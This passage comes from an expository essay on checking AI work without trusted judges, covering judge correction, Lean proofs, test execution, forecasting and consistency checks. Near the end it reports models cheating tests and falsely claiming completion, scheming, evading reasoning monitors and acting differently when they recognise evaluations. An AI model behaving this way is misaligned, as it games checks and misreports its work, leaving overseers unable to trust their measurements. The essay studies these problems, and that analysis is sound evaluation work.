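The labels are also opinions about which research would be worth doing, and nobody carried out the proposals to check them. A model that perfectly predicted the proposals' results might still disagree with the researchers. The 77% measures how well researchers predict one another's judgments on pairs that Baig and colleagues selected partly because one researcher had a clear preference. It can't measure how often researchers identify the better proposal.

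*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results as the standard instead. A model designs a series of machine-learning experiments on a fixed problem, another model writes the code, and the score depends on how well the resulting solution works. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half the computing time counts as twice as good. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best expert across eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

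This doesn't contradict TASTE, because designing the next experiment and judging someone else's proposal are different skills. *TasteVal* also gives models feedback after each experiment, whereas a judge in TASTE has to decide from the text alone. But a test that measured only agreement with the experts could not have shown that a model had surpassed them.

### What no method can estimate without correct answers

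If human labels are unreliable, a developer might instead have models estimate how far to trust other models. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a limit on this approach for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

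Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and a model judge approves 900 of them. If exactly those 900 are right, the calibration error is zero. If only 500 are right and the judge approved the other 400 because it shares the model's mistakes, the calibration error is 0.4. The questions, answers, confidence levels and verdicts are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.2, which is off by 0.2 in either case.

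The general theorem covers every method that uses no correct labels. It says that for any such method there is a case in which the expected error of its estimate is at least

min(L, 1)/2,

where L limits how fast the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With L at 1 or above, the bound is one half. A more capable judge doesn't lower it, and neither do more questions. The proof relies on a pair of indistinguishable cases, as Li and Cai's coin-toss example did.

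The bound of one half comes from the extreme case of a calibration error of 1, which would require, for instance, a model that is always right but has no confidence in any answer. Wang also proves the more useful result that, for any true calibration error δ up to 1, a method without labels can be wrong by at least δ/2.

Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration rests on a worst-case theorem. The theorem does not show that model judges are usually wrong, or that their verdicts are uninformative about which answers are right. In Wang's tests on the MMLU exam, confidence predicted accuracy, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.95 in three models. A developer who has good reason to believe that the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's can also draw conclusions that the theorem rules out in general, but that belief is hard to justify without labels.

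The theorem also does not apply once someone supplies correct labels. With m randomly chosen labels and a model that errs on a share ε of questions, the best possible estimate of calibration error is typically off by an amount proportional to (Lε/m)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test as results come in, the amount is proportional to (ε/m)^(1/2). For ε = 0.1, L = 1 and 1,000 labels, these expressions equal 0.046 and 0.010. The unknown constants in front of them could change the comparison, but in Wang's experiments, choosing what to test did reduce the estimation error faster.

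Labels also provide less information as models improve. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a random check of 100 answers will contain no errors about 90% of the time. Wang shows that with fewer than roughly 1/ε labels, where ε is the error rate, a miscalibration as large as the error rate is undetectable.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert verdicts

A company that wants to know how many of its summaries are acceptable can let a model judge every one and have experts check a random sample. It then combines the two:

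estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of all the summaries. On the sample, it approves 88% and the experts approve 78%. The estimate is 90 + (78 − 88) = 80%. This is higher than the experts' 78% because the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was slightly worse than the rest.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, for example because it scores long answers or its own style too highly. Because the sample is random, the average difference on the sample estimates the judge's average error on all the items, whatever its cause. If the experts check only the summaries that the judge scored with low confidence, instead of a random sample, the difference will reflect the judge's errors on those summaries and not on the others.

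A better model judge saves more expert verdicts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's grades with human grades for GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the paper's authors did the human grading, and they had an official answer and the relevant legal documents for each question.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

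The judge approved 62.1% of the answers and the human raters approved 72.0%, so the correction to the judge's rate is +9.9 points. Most of the disagreement came from the judge being stricter, for example by rejecting accurate answers that were not specific enough.

Suppose a judge like this one has graded many thousands of answers and people check 200 of them. The difference between the two verdicts is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is 0.117 − 0.099² = 0.107. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.107/200), or 2.3 percentage points. With the 200 human verdicts alone, it would be 3.2 points, and getting it down to 2.3 would take about 376 human verdicts, so the judge reduces the human checking needed by nearly half. A judge that disagreed with people on half of the answers would make the estimate less precise than the human verdicts alone.

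Another approach estimates how often the judge approves right answers (t) and wrong ones (u). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into its estimates of a model's performance. In the simplest version, if the judge approves a share s of the answers, the true share of right answers is

(s − u)/(t − u).

In the legal data, the judge approved 85% of the right answers (t = 61.2/72.0) and 3.2% of the wrong ones (u = 0.9/28.0). If it approved 70% of a newer model's answers, the formula would give an estimate of 81.7% right, while adding the old correction of 9.9 points would give 79.9%. The formula's estimate is higher because it accounts for the judge wrongly rejecting more answers when more of them are right. But it assumes that t and u stay the same, and u will rise if the newer model's wrong answers are harder to spot. Having human raters grade a fresh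 sample of each model's answers is safer than either calculation.

Neither correction identifies which unchecked summaries are bad or removes the experts' own mistakes. If the experts misread the foreign cases on liability, the estimate will approach their mistaken average rating as the sample grows.

### Training with few expert judgments

Training makes a judge's errors less stable, because the model learns to write whatever the judge overrates. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to correct for this on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective test of success. Their method repeats three steps:

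1. Train the model on a weak judge's scores until an expert's scores for its outputs start to fall.
2. Collect detailed written feedback from the expert on new outputs.
3. Use the feedback to improve the weak judge, then resume training.

They tested it on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and alignment experiment plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, the weak judge was based on the same model as the writer. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR), with training directly on the expert's scores as the ceiling.

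| Weak judge | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| With no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Even with the judge in the first row, the expert's scores determined when to stop training. Rubrics were no better than this baseline for the experiment plans, and for the stories they helped little after the first update. Fine-tuning worked better, but only with the expert's full written reasoning. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the judge on the expert's scores alone, the writing model learned to exploit it sooner. In the experiments with prompts, picking the outputs on which the weak judge was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert,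 was no better than picking at random.

"50 times fewer" expert judgments still meant about 3,000. At ten minutes each, the time TASTE's researchers spent on a proposal, they would take one person 500 hours.

The experts in this experiment were also models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. The results show that a weak judge can learn to imitate a stronger one from far fewer examples than direct training would need, but not that the stories or plans improved by human standards, because the same expert models supplied both the feedback and the final scores. If Opus 4.5 overrates a certain kind of flawed experiment, a model trained to propose more experiments of that kind would count as a success.

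## What can be checked without a competent judge?

Ye and Benton's results depend on the opinions of expert models, but some checks don't require anyone's opinion of the work. A program can verify a formal proof or run code against tests, and an evaluator can compare a forecast with what happened or check whether two of a model's answers contradict each other. These checks sometimes find mistakes that every human reader has missed. But someone still has to judge whether the proof, test or question captures what they wanted to know.

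### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics. A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof, and every step of the proof has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. A relatively small program called the kernel checks the steps. Checking them doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, and a longer proof only takes more time and memory to check.

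The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean. The agents produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Reading them at 1,000 lines an hour would take more than 20 working years, but Lean's kernel has checked every step.

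The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but the agents also had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but the proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof takes a different route here.

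Lean's kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

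A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can then be proved. If the author accidentally required n to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof. The Lean reference manual says the check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

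For the classification, someone has to confirm this by reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, or one line for every 7,700 in the whole proof. The definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family, come from a library written by AI. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

Xena considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the classification would be false and therefore impossible to prove. However, this doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers more than it should is easier to prove complete.

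A theorem can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems had accompanying Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who noticed only that the paper had Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the conjecture.

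A valid Lean proof doesn't make the written version correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. If they are right, the Lean proof is what establishes the theorem, and someone who studies the written proof may learn an argument that nobody has verified. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, though a mathematician may still be able to check a particular statement.

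The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and a separate one in a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

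Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that a standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover compiler bugs. Breitner, who created con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Most readers are now more likely to find a problem by checking the theorem's statement than by checking the kernel.

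Little professional work can be stated in Lean. For the supply contract, a formal proof could establish the last day for giving notice, provided that the terms mean what the lawyer thinks they mean, but not how a foreign court will interpret the phrase about liability.

### Execution

Programs rarely come with a formal proof, but a developer can run them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how being able to run programs helped models improve at code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from running a program's tests or comparing an answer with a known solution, so no person has to read each attempt.

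A passing test establishes that the program gave the right output for one input. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, assuming that the tests resemble real use and that the program's author didn't know them. If a company wants a program that works out the last cancellation date for any contract, but tests it on five contracts the author has seen, a program that only stores those five dates will pass every test and be useless for a sixth contract.

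Even a large random test will probably miss a rare fault. If the program goes wrong on one input in a million, it will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. A planted weakness could easily be that rare.

Models do try to pass tests without doing the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, since such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Impossible tasks are useful because a model whose solution passes must have cheated, so evaluators can catch it without understanding the code. When a task can be solved, a pass alone doesn't show whether the model cheated.

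Simulations can test work that would be slow or risky to try out for real, but the simulator may not behave like the real setting. A purchasing agent might learn that simulated suppliers always accept the third offer, and its savings would disappear when it negotiated with real ones. Yang and colleagues list such environment errors among the risks of training models on tasks and settings that other models have built.

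### Outcomes

Events can score a forecast even if no person could have made a better one. The Brier score, a common measure, is

(f − o)²,

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems and scores them using its own points system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots lowered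 the bot team's score, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

The professionals competed against the bots rather than judging their forecasts, so the score could have shown that the bots were better.

Outcomes are a noisy standard, however. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. The first forecaster's average Brier score is better by only 0.01, but luck typically moves the gap on a single question by about 0.09. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

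Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. Wilson published the summer results on December 1, and a forecast about 2036 can't be checked until 2036. Researchers can test models on past questions instead, but the answers may be in the training data. Some subjects, such as pandemics before 2020, also have few suitable past questions.

Some predictions can never be checked against an outcome. If a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody learns what the suspect would have done if released. If the company settles its dispute over late delivery, no court will rule on the liability clause. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when many customers withdraw their money because they believe a prediction that their bank will fail.

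### Consistency

A contradiction between forecasts can reveal an error before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a court will enforce a liability cap and 0.4 that it will not. The correct probabilities must add up to 1, but these total 1.1, so the two errors together come to at least 0.1. At least one forecast must therefore be off by 0.05 or more, though the check doesn't show which.

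Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

They tested it on chess, where programs have long been better than people. One of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave its rating almost unchanged, and even an amateur can see why. The table shows how often Leela's rating changed anyway.

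| Change to the position | By more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to 0 because the move allowed White to checkmate. Large failures were rare, but a search designed to find them found up to nine times more than random sampling. Using eight times as much computation per position reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

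Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions, where people often disagree about the right answer. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. A program that refused bail to everyone would pass this check. The researchers also tested a model that predicts human rights violations. When they reworded the fact that the model treated as most important, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

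The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. When GPT-4 forecast both, the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. Telling it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so better results on one check don't guarantee better results on another.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), the researchers measured contradictions by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For a probability a for an event and b for its negation, the profit is

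−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

For 0.7 and 0.4 this is 0.011, just above the 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. For 0.99 and 0.11, which also add up to 1.1, it is 0.057. The second contradiction is worse because the chance that the event won't happen is 1% according to one forecast and 11% according to the other.

Paleka and colleagues then compared these scores with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. The most informative check tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Its results correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Error rates on the MMLU exam correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the check did more than pick out generally capable models. But the study covered only a few forecasters,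 and some checks were uninformative. The negation check, for example, correlated at 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

When the researchers corrected a model's contradictions directly, its forecasts became more consistent on the corrected checks but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several methods that train models to be more coherent. A developer who uses them should keep some checks out of training, because a good score on the checks used in training may only reflect practice.

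Newer evidence on the consistency of models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models correctly handled mutually exclusive and nested events. However, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) reported that systems competitive with expert forecasters still often broke the rules of probability. The results may differ because mutual exclusivity and nesting are among the easiest relations between events to notice.

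Yuan and colleagues also warn that simple repairs can make forecasts less accurate. Lowering forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35 makes them sum to 1, but it makes the first forecast worse if 0.7 was right. They trained a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before reconciling them, which improved consistency and accuracy.

Even perfect consistency can't rule out a mistake that all the answers share. If a model has learned the wrong rule of foreign law, it may apply that rule to every rewording of the liability question and never contradict itself.

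### What is left for alignment

Some alignment research suits automatic checking. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a score, so an agent could try a method, measure the result and try again.

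Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the most important safety judgments can't be checked this way. Before releasing a new model, a developer needs to estimate how likely it is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Measuring this directly would require putting the model in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and then have to judge what the results imply.

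Methods such as debate try to break a hard judgment into parts that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts would still be matters of judgment. For example, an assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment with one deliberately misaligned model is to a different, more capable one. Experts can disagree about that, much as researchers in the TASTE study disagreed about which proposals were better. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

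Someone then has to combine the parts. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% credence that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, which puts the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds 2 to 1 and the probability about 33%. Automated research makes this overlap more likely, because copies of one model share training data and habits of reasoning.

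Later experiments in physics tend to expose such mistakes, but with a highly capable model, the first sign that a safety assessment was wrong could be the harm the assessment was supposed to prevent.

These two papers are compatible. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had scores for the failures they wanted to reduce, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what such scores imply about a more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without an experiment, and they accept that many errors in today's AI research are fairly easy to catch. They suggest testing their concern on finished research projects whose results the models haven't seen, so that known outcomes could replace expert opinion.

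Even a measurable failure may be hard to measure in a model that recognises tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way when it believes nobody is watching. Suppose it misbehaves on a share m of tasks when it thinks it is unobserved, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

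m(1 − r).

If m is 2% and r is 80%, the measured rate is 0.4%. If a new version recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The model appears four times safer although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but this recognition makes good results harder to interpret.

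A developer can look for such a difference with a kind of consistency check that gives the model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. If the model misbehaves only in the disguised version, the obvious tests can't be trusted. If it behaves well in both, it may have recognized the disguised version as a test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this could easily happen when AI agents build the tests, because an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py".
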